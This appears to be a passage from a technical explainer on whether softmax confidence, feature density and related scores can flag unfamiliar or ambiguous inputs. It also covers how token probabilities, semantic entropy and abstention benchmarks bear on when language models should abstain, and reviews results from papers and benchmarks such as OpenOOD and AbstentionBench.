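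Ziomek and colleagues also showed that the guarantee depends on the training process. Some networks with layer normalisation have weights that fit the training data well and still produce outputs of any size. Even when outputs are bounded, confidence can be high. If the gap between two logits levels off at 6, the confidence levels off at 99.8%, well above any threshold an operator is likely to choose.

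Many recent networks replace the ReLU with smooth functions such as the GELU, which is close to zero for very negative inputs and nearly linear for large positive ones. Ulmer and Cinà left open whether their results extend to the GELU. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) found that the output of a GELU network diverged on both sides, although they note that the shape of a single GELU suggests it should grow on one side and flatten on the other. This single measurement is not a proof, but it gives no reason to expect smooth activations to solve the problem.

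### Why softmax does better than the theorem suggests

Softmax confidence can detect unfamiliar images, which is puzzling if it rises far from the training data. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, noted that it reaches an AUROC of 75% to 99% on standard tests, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty typically add only 1 to 5 points. They argued that pictures of simple two-dimensional problems have misled people. With two features, the obvious way to make an unusual input is to make the numbers bigger, but a photograph of a shirt is not a handwritten digit with larger pixel values.

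Pearce and colleagues identified two features of trained networks that help lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. One is the arrangement of the boundaries between classes. You can picture the last layer's weights for each class as an arrow. Training tends to make the arrows about equally long and to spread them evenly, at 120° to each other with three classes and about 96° with ten. Pearce and colleagues proved that this layout minimises the cross-entropy loss under some simplifying assumptions. The layout also leaves a lot of room near the boundaries, where confidence is low.

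To test whether the layout matters, they trained networks on three kinds of handwritten digit, some with the last layer's weights frozen in various positions and others with those weights free to move. All the networks classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only those with the ideal layout or free weights were good at detecting images of clothing.

It also helps that deep layers learn to respond to whatever distinguishes the training classes, such as the loops and strokes of digits. An unfamiliar image usually contains fewer of these patterns, or contains them in odd combinations, so the final features are weaker. Weaker features act like a higher temperature, so halving their strength lowers the MSP as much as a temperature of 2 would, ignoring any constant terms.

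Pearce and colleagues looked for this filtering effect by giving a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns of 9 × 9 pixels. The patterns that made it most confident were noisy but resembled digits. This is some evidence that high confidence is not scattered arbitrarily across possible images.

### Extrapolation or overlap?

Softmax confidence still misses many unfamiliar inputs, and Pearce and colleagues investigated two possible reasons. The first is extrapolation, where an unfamiliar input produces unusual final features, but in a region where the softmax is confident. The second is overlap, where an unfamiliar input has the same final features as a familiar one, so no score computed from those features could distinguish the two.

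They compared a softmax score, the entropy of the probabilities, with a score based on how densely the training examples cover each part of the space of final features. The density score can detect unusual features even where the softmax is confident. They attributed its improvement over softmax to extrapolation, and whatever still separated it from a perfect 100% to overlap. These are the results for networks trained from scratch, each tested against four other datasets:

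| Trained on | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, density | Points lost to extrapolation | Points lost to overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| House numbers | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Average | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

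(The paper prints 0.7 for overlap on CIFAR-10, but both the density score and the average imply 10.7.)

Pearce and colleagues concluded that overlap causes more of the loss than extrapolation, on average across five datasets. But extrapolation accounted for most of the loss on the two simplest datasets, and overlap for most of it on the other three. The overlap figure may also be too high because it includes any loss caused by shortcomings of the density score, although they put a lot of effort into tuning that score. The extrapolation figure includes losses from familiar images that are legitimately hard to classify.

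Pearce and colleagues found that starting from a network already trained on ImageNet almost removed both problems, with an average AUROC of 99.0% even for the plain MSP. But those tests used satellite images, tissue scans, pets, flowers and bean leaves, which are easy to tell apart. They say that softmax confidence may do worse on other kinds of unfamiliar data, and that they did not consider images altered to fool the network.

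### Drifting towards the average label

Later work supports the idea that unfamiliar images weaken a network's features. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on increasingly unusual inputs, such as noisy photographs and sketches. As the inputs became more unusual, the predictions tended towards the best constant prediction a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy, this prediction gives each label a probability equal to its share of the training data.

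Kang and colleagues give an explanation similar to that of Pearce and colleagues. The weights in the later layers respond mainly to a narrow set of directions, and the features of unfamiliar inputs mostly point in other directions, so the signal fades from layer to layer until the constants that each layer adds determine the output. Kang and colleagues found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, and do not claim to know exactly when outputs drift toward a constant in this way.

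This does not contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem, which concerns inputs that grow without bound. Kang and colleagues' theoretical analysis considers only inputs whose length is at most 1. An input can be unfamiliar because it points in a new direction, which tends to weaken the features, or because it is far too large, which strengthens them. Image benchmarks mostly test new directions. A spreadsheet column whose values have three extra zeros would make the inputs too large.

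The drift can make a system abstain automatically if its training objective includes that option. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action: 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any particular class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5. A network whose predictions drift towards these averages will abstain, because 0 is the highest reward. In their experiments, the network abstained more often as the images became less like the training data, while an ordinary classifier without a threshold never abstained.

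With a threshold on the MSP, the benefit depends on how common each label was in the training data. If ten classes were equally common, the drift takes the MSP towards 10%, and almost any threshold will catch the input. But suppose 95% of the proposals used to train the hospital's policy classifier were labelled "unacceptable". For a strange proposal, the classifier's confidence in "unacceptable" would then drift towards 95%, and with a threshold of 0.8 the verdict would stand without human review.

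## Can these scores tell an unfamiliar input from an ambiguous one?

Confidence tends to fall on unfamiliar images, but it also falls on familiar images whose label is hard to predict. An operator cannot tell from a low score alone which kind of image produced it. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a better formula for the score won't fix this, because the classifier never learned to tell the two cases apart.

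### Which label, or from where?

A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels to assign, while out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to identify inputs that come from a different distribution than the training data. Classifiers are often uncertain about OOD inputs, since an unfamiliar image may have few features of any known class. But a classifier can also be uncertain about a familiar input that fits several labels, or confident about an unfamiliar one that fits a single label very well.

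Li and colleagues produced the second kind of failure by training a small network to tell cars from trucks and then showing it dogs. The network classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. It had only needed features that separate trucks from cars, and the dogs had the truck-like ones. Since the confidence values for dogs and trucks overlapped entirely, no threshold could separate them.

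Using the network's internal features instead of its logits doesn't necessarily help. Another of their networks learned to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with its features for cats. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the features normally vary. Its AUROC for detecting the dogs was 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

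### Ambiguous photographs and confident stripes

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects that each have their own label, such as a laptop on a desk. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find these multi-label images. They come from the same source as the training data, so a detector should accept them. But the networks were much less certain about them than about other ImageNet images. The AUROC for separating them from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of new classes, was only about 60%.

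Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *One Model, Many Behaviors*, found a similar weakness with images that the classifier gets wrong. They tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. The table compares the AUROCs of the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and two detectors that use internal features. KNN measures the distance to the nearest training examples, and GRAM looks for unusual patterns of activity in early and late layers.

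| Score | Right from wrong answers | Correctly classified images from OOD | Misclassified images from OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.8% | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 63.2% | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 50.0% | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The MSP is the best of the three at catching mistakes, and for the same reason it is the worst at telling a difficult familiar image from an unfamiliar one. GRAM is useless for catching mistakes but scores easy and difficult familiar images alike. This is a good reason to use two scores. The MSP can detect more than mistakes, though. The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* reports that, on the network with standard training, all 21 detectors, including the MSP, did better than chance at separating misclassified images from OOD ones.

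The opposite error, high confidence on unfamiliar images, is also common. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on the "Striped" class of Textures, a collection of surface patterns. Scores based on logits distinguished these images from ImageNet photographs about as well as chance, because the networks were equally confident on both.

They also measured FPR95 for 14 networks on three OOD collections (ImageNet-OOD, Textures and the nature photographs of iNaturalist). It averaged 66.5% for the MSP and above 60% for each of the largest logit, the entropy of the probabilities and the energy score, so most of the unfamiliar images passed the threshold.

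### The same test with sentences

In a language test, Li and colleagues used BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI. Each example in Multi-NLI is a pair of sentences, and the model must judge whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The unfamiliar inputs came from SNLI, whose sentences are based on image captions, and QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

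On SNLI, the four scores had an FPR95 between 95.0% and 95.7%. A random score would have an FPR95 of 95%, so none of them detected the change. On QNLI, the paper's table gives 82.6% to 88.4%, although its main text gives a figure above 92%. Either way, the scores missed most of the unfamiliar pairs.

The SNLI result is a weak example of failure, because SNLI uses the same three labels for the same task and BART may well classify its sentences correctly. If it does, the system should accept them. QNLI is a better example, since it is hard to say what it would mean for a sentence to contradict a question.

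### How the scores currently rank

The most widely used comparison is OpenOOD, a benchmark that Zhang and colleagues maintain with public code and a leaderboard. It divides unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution (OOD), images into a hard group called near OOD and an easy group called far OOD. For CIFAR, the near group contains other photographs of objects, and the far group contains digits, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the groups are based on how well detectors performed. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

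These are the AUROCs, with near OOD first and far OOD second. Outlier Exposure, which trains the network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of outliers, has no ImageNet result because suitable outliers are hard to find.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% / 90.7% | 80.3% / 77.8% | 83.3% / 90.1% | 76.0% / 85.2% |
| ODIN | 82.9% / 88.0% | 79.9% / 79.3% | 80.3% / 91.7% | 74.8% / 89.5% |
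| Energy | 87.6% / 91.2% | 80.9% / 79.8% | 82.5% / 90.9% | 75.9% / 89.5% |
| KNN | 90.6% / 93.0% | 80.2% / 82.4% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8% / 96.0% | 88.3% / 81.4% | 84.8% / 89.0% | – |

Energy beats the MSP on far OOD in all four columns, by as much as 4.3 points on ImageNet. On near OOD it is slightly ahead on CIFAR-100 and slightly behind elsewhere. ODIN never beats the MSP on near OOD.

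The supplement to *RankOOD* (2026) repeats these figures alongside newer methods and adds the FPR95. It labels one column "TinyImageNet", but the numbers match OpenOOD's for ImageNet-200. RankOOD trains a network to put all the classes in a consistent order for each kind of image, then looks for inputs that break the order.

| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% / 31.7% | 54.8% / 58.7% | 54.8% / 35.4% |
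| ODIN | 76.2% / 57.6% | 57.9% / 58.9% | 66.8% / 34.2% |
| Energy | 61.3% / 41.7% | 55.6% / 56.6% | 60.2% / 34.9% |
| Outlier Exposure | 19.8% / 13.1% | 30.7% / 54.8% | 52.3% / 34.2% |
| RankOOD | 31.7% / 21.0% | 52.6% / 47.4% | 50.1% / 27.7% |

On CIFAR-10, energy accepts more unfamiliar images than the MSP in both groups. Liu and colleagues found the reverse when they introduced the energy score, with a lower average FPR95 for energy, but they used a different network and mostly different unfamiliar images. Energy may therefore not be the better choice for a new system.

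Zhang and colleagues found that no method performed best on every benchmark. A method's ranking can also depend on how it is implemented. GRAM does badly in OpenOOD, with an AUROC of 61.7% on near OOD for ImageNet, but it came second on average in Krumpl and colleagues' tests. Those tests used a version closer to the original design, and their unfamiliar images included digits and synthetic patterns.

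The familiar images in these benchmarks are also easy to recognize as familiar. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes to ImageNet's familiar images, the MSP's AUROC fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near OOD and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far OOD. The detectors tended to treat the added pictures as unfamiliar, even though a person would still recognize a blurry dog as a dog.

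### Training on outliers

Outlier Exposure has the best near-OOD figures in the first table, and for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the margin is large. Its loss is

L = (cross-entropy on familiar images) + α × (cross-entropy between an even split and the network's probabilities on outliers),

where α sets how much the outliers count.

As with fine-tuned energy, the gains depend on which outliers the engineer picks. In OpenOOD, the training outliers for CIFAR-100 were similar to Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. On the far-OOD test sets, which looked quite different from those outliers, Outlier Exposure did worse than KNN. Li and colleagues used the same outliers with CIFAR-10 and found that Outlier Exposure improved detection on most datasets of new classes but not on handwritten digits.

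They also found that the network trained with outliers was more than 10% less accurate than an ordinary one on images of CIFAR-10's own classes that had been photographed or processed differently. In Zhang and colleagues' results, accuracy on ordinary test images fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%, so an engineer who checked only those images would miss most of the loss.

Outlier Exposure can also make unfamiliar and ambiguous inputs harder to tell apart, because it trains the network to split probability evenly across the classes when an input is unfamiliar. With ten classes this may not matter much. A photograph that could be a dog or a fox might have an MSP of 50%, while an outlier's would be 10%. With two classes, an ambiguous input and an outlier would both have an MSP of 50%. If the hospital's policy classifier had been trained with Outlier Exposure, a proposal about parking at an airport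 would have the same MSP as a familiar kind of proposal that the ethics officer approves half the time.

An extra class for unfamiliar inputs avoids that problem, but it also depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples for the extra class. The extra class caught bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did not reliably catch hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

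### Do larger models solve it?

Larger models do better, but performance improves slowly with size. On ImageNet-OOD, Li and colleagues measured an FPR95 for the MSP of 83.2% with ResNet-18, a small network, and 56.2% with the largest version of DINOv2, trained on a huge collection of internet images.

To find out how much of the remaining error was avoidable, they trained a simple classifier on the networks' internal features, using examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No real detector has such examples, so this "oracle" gives a rough upper limit for scores based on those features. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, its AUROC was more than 5 points below 100%. The best practical detector scored well below the oracle.

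Much of the gap came from irrelevant features. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated ImageNet from a particular OOD dataset, detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points on average for four networks. But the best directions for one dataset often made detection worse on another, so an operator who doesn't know which OOD inputs will arrive can't choose the directions in advance.

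*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) measured the same kind of gap with a detector that switches off parts of a network and records how the network's features respond. In 19 settings, a classifier trained with OOD examples could identify the unfamiliar inputs from these responses with an AUROC of 87% to 100%. No detector without such examples matched this performance. For newsgroup posts about Apple hardware, for example, the AUROC was 88% with OOD examples and 51% to 60% without them.

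Balachandran also showed that a bad result can come from a faulty test. A detector had an AUROC of 32.6%, well below chance, when office memos served as the unfamiliar inputs. But memos had been among the network's training classes, so the detector was right to score them as familiar. Retraining the network without memos raised the AUROC to 91.1%. This kind of error is easy to remove, unlike those Li and colleagues describe, and Balachandran treats the two findings as complementary.

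More accurate networks don't always detect unfamiliar inputs better either. In Krumpl and colleagues' tests, the network with standard training classified 76.2% of ImageNet images correctly and had an average AUROC of 89.1% over all detectors. The most accurate network classified 80.9% correctly, but its average AUROC was 74.3%. Some modern training techniques compress a network's features, which leaves less distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

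Very high detection scores for large models also need checking. Li and colleagues found that detection on ImageNet-OOD jumped for networks first trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection. Those networks had already learned about the supposedly new classes, because the ImageNet-OOD images come from ImageNet-21K.

### Splitting the uncertainty in two

One alternative is to measure ambiguity and unfamiliarity separately. An ensemble can do this by comparing the entropy of its averaged prediction with the entropy of each network's own prediction. The entropy of a set of probabilities is

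H(p) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

With two classes, entropy runs from 0 bits, when one class is certain, to 1 bit for an even split. The decomposition is

H(average prediction) = average of H(each prediction) + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, which is high if the individual networks are unsure. Mutual information is the epistemic part, which is high if the networks disagree with one another. Suppose ten networks sort photographs into dogs and foxes:

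| Input | Probability of "dog" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grainy night photograph | 0.5 from all ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Tractor | 0.99 from five, 0.01 from five | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Bus | 0.99 from all ten | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Sandwich | 0.5 from all ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The averaged MSP is 50% for both the night photograph and the tractor, but the decomposition separates them. The decomposition fails on the other two unfamiliar inputs, the bus and the sandwich. All the networks confidently mistake the bus for a dog, so it passes as one, and they are all unsure about the sandwich, so it looks like an ambiguous photograph.

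Andreas (2021) argued in a research note that an ideal classifier would assign equal probability to every class on any unfamiliar input. As the networks in an ensemble get closer to that ideal, they agree more, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty, which reflects their disagreement, shrinks. Andreas therefore hypothesized that this uncertainty is not generally a useful measure for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. This matters in practice because Outlier Exposure trains each network to assign equal probabilities to outliers. An engineer who combined it with an ensemble and then looked only at disagreement could lose the signal that the outliers had provided.

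### Pairing softmax with feature density

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) uses one network to measure both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It uses softmax entropy for the first and feature density, which Pearce and colleagues compared with softmax entropy, for the second. This works only if the network is designed to keep unfamiliar inputs from overlapping with familiar ones in feature space.

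The paper tested the idea on handwritten digits mixed with deliberately ambiguous ones, with pictures of clothing as the unfamiliar inputs. Softmax entropy alone separated the clothing from the digits with an AUROC of about 84% on all three networks. The entropies of the ambiguous digits and the clothing overlapped, so a threshold low enough to catch most of the clothing would also have rejected many of the digits. Standard test sets contain few ambiguous images, as Pearce and colleagues point out, which may be why softmax scores do better on them.

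A simpler test used two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. The softmax entropy of a single network and the total entropy of an ensemble were high only along the boundary between the crescents. Feature density signalled unfamiliarity everywhere except on the crescents.

An operator could check feature density first, then softmax entropy. If the density is below a threshold, the system refers the input to a reviewer as unfamiliar. If the density is acceptable but the entropy is high, the system refers it as ambiguous. The reviewer then knows whether to work out what the input is or decide which label fits best.

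### Adding the scores together

Other methods combine a feature score and a softmax score into a single number, so an abstention trigger can use one threshold for both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues tested a simple version, Hybrid-Add, which puts Mahalanobis distance and the MSP on a common scale and adds them. They also tested ViM, a more elaborate method that combines features with logits.

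Hybrid-Add beat both of its component scores on Textures for some networks, so the two scores sometimes catch different inputs. It had no clear advantage on iNaturalist and ImageNet-OOD, and ViM did not consistently beat the MSP or Mahalanobis distance either. In OpenOOD's ImageNet results, ViM had a higher AUROC than the MSP for far OOD (92.7% vs. 85.2%) but a lower one for near OOD (72.1% vs. 76.0%).

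Adding the scores together also loses the reason for a low total. Suppose the feature score and the softmax score both run from −1 to 1, with higher meaning safer. A familiar but ambiguous photograph might get 1 for its features and −1 for its softmax. A strange image that the network confidently misclassifies might get −1 for its features and 1 for its softmax. Both total 0, as does an image that scores 0 on each. Separate thresholds at −0.5 would flag the first image as ambiguous and the second as unfamiliar, and would accept the third.

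Neither approach can help when familiar and unfamiliar inputs have overlapping features, as the cats and dogs did.

### Does epistemic uncertainty disappear with more data?

Li and colleagues have a deeper objection to measuring unfamiliarity by epistemic uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which set of weights is right, and it shrinks with more training data. If a model were trained on unlimited pictures of dogs and foxes, its epistemic uncertainty would be close to zero even for a picture of a tractor, although the tractor would be as unfamiliar as before.

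Under the formula behind Kristiadi and colleagues' Bayesian last layer, more training data can raise confidence on an unfamiliar input. If the gap between two logits on that input has a mean of 3 and a variance of 36, the confidence is 68%. If a hundred times as much data reduces the variance to 0.36, the confidence rises to 94%, almost the same as the 95% of a network with no uncertainty in its weights.

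Li and colleagues tested this by fitting such a layer to the features of a network trained on ImageNet, with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as the classes. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse, approaching that of an ordinary layer with fixed weights.

One possible reply is that training data reduces uncertainty only about the weights it affects. If no picture of a dog or fox activates some feature, more of those pictures won't determine what weight the feature should have. The networks' predictions could therefore still differ on a tractor that activates it. Such disagreement can reveal inputs with new features, but not those whose features overlap with familiar ones.

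Measuring feature density is another way to avoid this objection, because it does not depend on uncertainty about the weights. More data makes the estimate of where familiar features lie more accurate, and the tractor's density can stay low. The objection therefore applies much more to ensembles and Bayesian layers than to *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*.

But density has problems too. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian to each class's features in an ImageNet network, then deliberately worsened the fit by replacing the Gaussians' measured shape with a sphere. Detection of ImageNet-OOD improved steadily as the fit got worse. They also describe a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each breed of dog is a hundred times rarer than each breed of cat, so a model that learned the frequency of every breed would assign any dog a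 far lower probability than any cat. Someone has to decide which differences count as unfamiliar, because the training data alone do not determine that.

### Several fitting labels are not a dispute

In these tests, an ambiguous input is one that several labels fit. The photograph of a laptop on a desk is ambiguous because the labelling scheme allows only one answer, even though viewers can all agree that it shows both.

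People disagree about whether the hospital should adopt or reject the lung transplant proposal, and it cannot do both. Yet an ensemble trained on the ethics officer's consistent labels would show little aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty, and the proposal's feature density would be high.

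## Do token probabilities tell a language model when to abstain?

A language model writes by repeated classification, where the classes are tokens (words or pieces of words). At each step the network computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary, a softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the system picks a token. Every step therefore has an MSP and an energy, just as classifying a photograph does. But most answers take many steps, so an engineer has to choose which step to score or how to combine the scores.

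### From one token to a whole answer

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. If the prompt asks for only a letter, the probability of the letter the model chooses can serve as the confidence score.

*HD-NDEs* (2025) describes scoring a sentence by either the average or the largest value of −ln p over its tokens, where p is each token's probability. Suppose a ten-token sentence gives the year of a treaty. Nine tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the year has 0.10. The average is 0.24, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.79, so the doubtful year hardly stands out. The largest value, 2.30, identifies it, but a harmless, unusual adjective could produce the same value.

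Multiplying token probabilities works badly for long answers. If each of 500 tokens has a probability of 0.99, the product is 0.7%. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) tested a method that multiplies per-token confidences, and its scores were close to zero for all long answers, right or wrong.

Energy can be applied to language models in the same way. *HIDE and Seek* (2025) sums the exponentiated logits over the whole vocabulary, and *D²HScore* (2025) averages the resulting energy over the tokens of an answer. Both use it as a baseline for detecting hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers. The earlier objection still applies, because adding a constant to every logit at one step changes the energy but not the text.

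### Does a confident letter mean a right answer?

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with two phrasings of the prompt and about 600,000 prompts in total. The probabilities were consistently too high, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. But the probabilities of the better models did help to separate right answers from wrong ones:

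| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, top logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 69.4% | 63.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 61.6% | 62.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 81.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.3% | 75.7% | – |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 85.5% | – |

Across all 14 models, the correlation between accuracy and the MSP's AUROC was 0.83. The MSP beat the top logit on 10 of the 12 models with both scores, which matches the results for photographs. Both scores did worst on WinoGrande, a dataset of sentences with deliberately tricky references, where the MSP's average AUROC was 57.9%.

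Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost c points. If the probabilities were accurate, Chow's rule would set the threshold for answering at 1/2 for c = 1 and 2/3 for c = 2. Because the probabilities were inflated, Plaut and colleagues instead chose each model's threshold using 20 labelled questions. With c = 2, the score per 100 questions rose from 1.7 to 27.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 60.0 to 65.2 for GPT-4 Turbo. With c = 1, the gains were only 4.3 and 0.3 points, because abstaining also gives up some right answers.

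### What preference training does to confidence

These models are now old, but the cause of their overconfidence is still relevant. A base model learns only to predict text, and its training loss, cross-entropy, rewards accurate probabilities. Developers then usually train the model on human preferences, which makes preferred responses more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the model to maximise a reward minus β times a measure of how far it has moved from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) optimises the same objective directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

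*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) argues that this goal itself produces overconfidence. Ideally, the training multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a model is evenly split between answers A and B, and raters, who are unsure themselves, prefer A 60% of the time. The standard model of preferences gives A a reward that is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, higher than B's. With β = 1, the trained model would give A a probability of 60%. With β = 0.1, the odds in favor of A would be exp(4.05), or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98.3%.

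In experiments, too, the training method affects calibration. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base version and one fine-tuned with cross-entropy were better calibrated than a version also trained with DPO. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the same contrast for Qwen3-4B trained with each method on identical data. Its DPO run used a β of 0.05, which allows even more extreme probabilities than in the example.

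Müller and colleagues tested base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five providers on four multiple-choice datasets. Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, although Mistral's did not. Müller and colleagues conclude that such scores have lost the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, and that temperature scaling cannot restore it.

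That conclusion may be too strong. Scores that are all close to 1 can still rank answers well, as the MSP did for photographs, and Plaut and colleagues found useful rankings in badly calibrated models. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) also found token confidence above 0.8 for both right and wrong answers, and attributed this to a compressed range rather than a failure to tell them apart. An engineer should therefore measure the score's AUROC on their own questions before discarding it.

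### Many wordings of one answer

Outside multiple choice, a low probability may only mean that there are several ways to phrase an answer. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to complete answers about two capitals:

| Probability | Capital of France | Capital of Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | "Paris" | "Sydney" |
| 0.3 | "It's Paris" | "Canberra" |
| 0.3 | "The capital is Paris" | "Melbourne" |
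| Entropy over wordings | 1.57 bits | 1.57 bits |
| Entropy over meanings | 0 bits | 1.57 bits |

The top probability is 0.4 in both columns, so a model using a threshold on it would either answer both questions or abstain on both. The difference appears only when you add up the probabilities of answers that mean the same thing.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar turned this idea into a score, semantic entropy, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023):

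1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Group the answers that have the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, as judged by a separate language model.
3. Add up the probabilities in each group and compute the entropy over the groups.

A recent variant, *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), does the grouping with distances between numerical representations of the answers, which avoids the test for implication.

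Nakkiran and colleagues tested whether language models' confidence in the meaning of their answers is calibrated. They sampled 50 answers per question, grouped them by meaning, and used the largest group's share as the confidence. In more than 650 evaluations on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident.

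Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to the training loss. If a model is 70% confident in a group of questions but right on only 60% of them, lowering its confidence would reduce its cross-entropy. Training should find such an easy improvement if the model can predict, before it writes the first token, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no improvements of this kind remain. They conjecture that training finds these improvements, and their experiments support this.

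### When every sample repeats the same mistake

Semantic entropy fails if a model gives the same wrong answer every time, because the entropy is then zero. Ma, Pan and colleagues report in *Semantic Energy* (2025) that nearly half of the unanimous answers in some datasets were wrong. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that semantic entropy is exactly the aleatoric part of a single model's uncertainty, so it leaves out the epistemic part.

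Ma and colleagues proposed a score based on logits instead. They group the sampled answers as before, then average minus the logit of each token that the model chose. A lower value means more confidence. These are the AUROCs for separating right answers from wrong ones on two sets of factual questions, one in Chinese (CSQA) and one in English (TriviaQA):

| Model and questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic energy | Semantic energy, unanimous answers only |
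|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 71.6% | 76.1% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6% | 74.8% | 62.1% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 77.4% | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 75.1% | 81.0% | 65.8% |

Semantic entropy scores 50% by construction on unanimous answers, so it is easy to beat there. These results also don't prove that the height of the logits is what helps. A token's negative logit equals −ln p plus the energy over the vocabulary, so the score mixes an ordinary token probability with the quantity that softmax discards, and either could be responsible for the gain. Even in the best of the four cases, a threshold on the score that kept 95% of the right answers would still accept 63.7% of the wrong ones.

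Sampling many answers may not be worth the extra computation. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, generate one answer and combine the average and maximum entropy of its tokens. On eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this method's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample many answers.

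### Questions with no answer

All these tests assume that a right answer exists. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out essential details. For example, one user asks how much prednisone to give their dog after a vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the benchmark's 20 datasets by deleting the context from mathematics and science questions.

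The evaluation covered 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. Another language model judged whether each response abstained, counting requests for the missing detail as abstention, and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time. The main measure was the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

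Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from and found that training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even on mathematics, where the reasoning models were more accurate. Raising one reasoning model's budget from 512 up to 4,096 tokens further improved accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The models' reasoning often included statements of doubt that were not reflected in the final answer.

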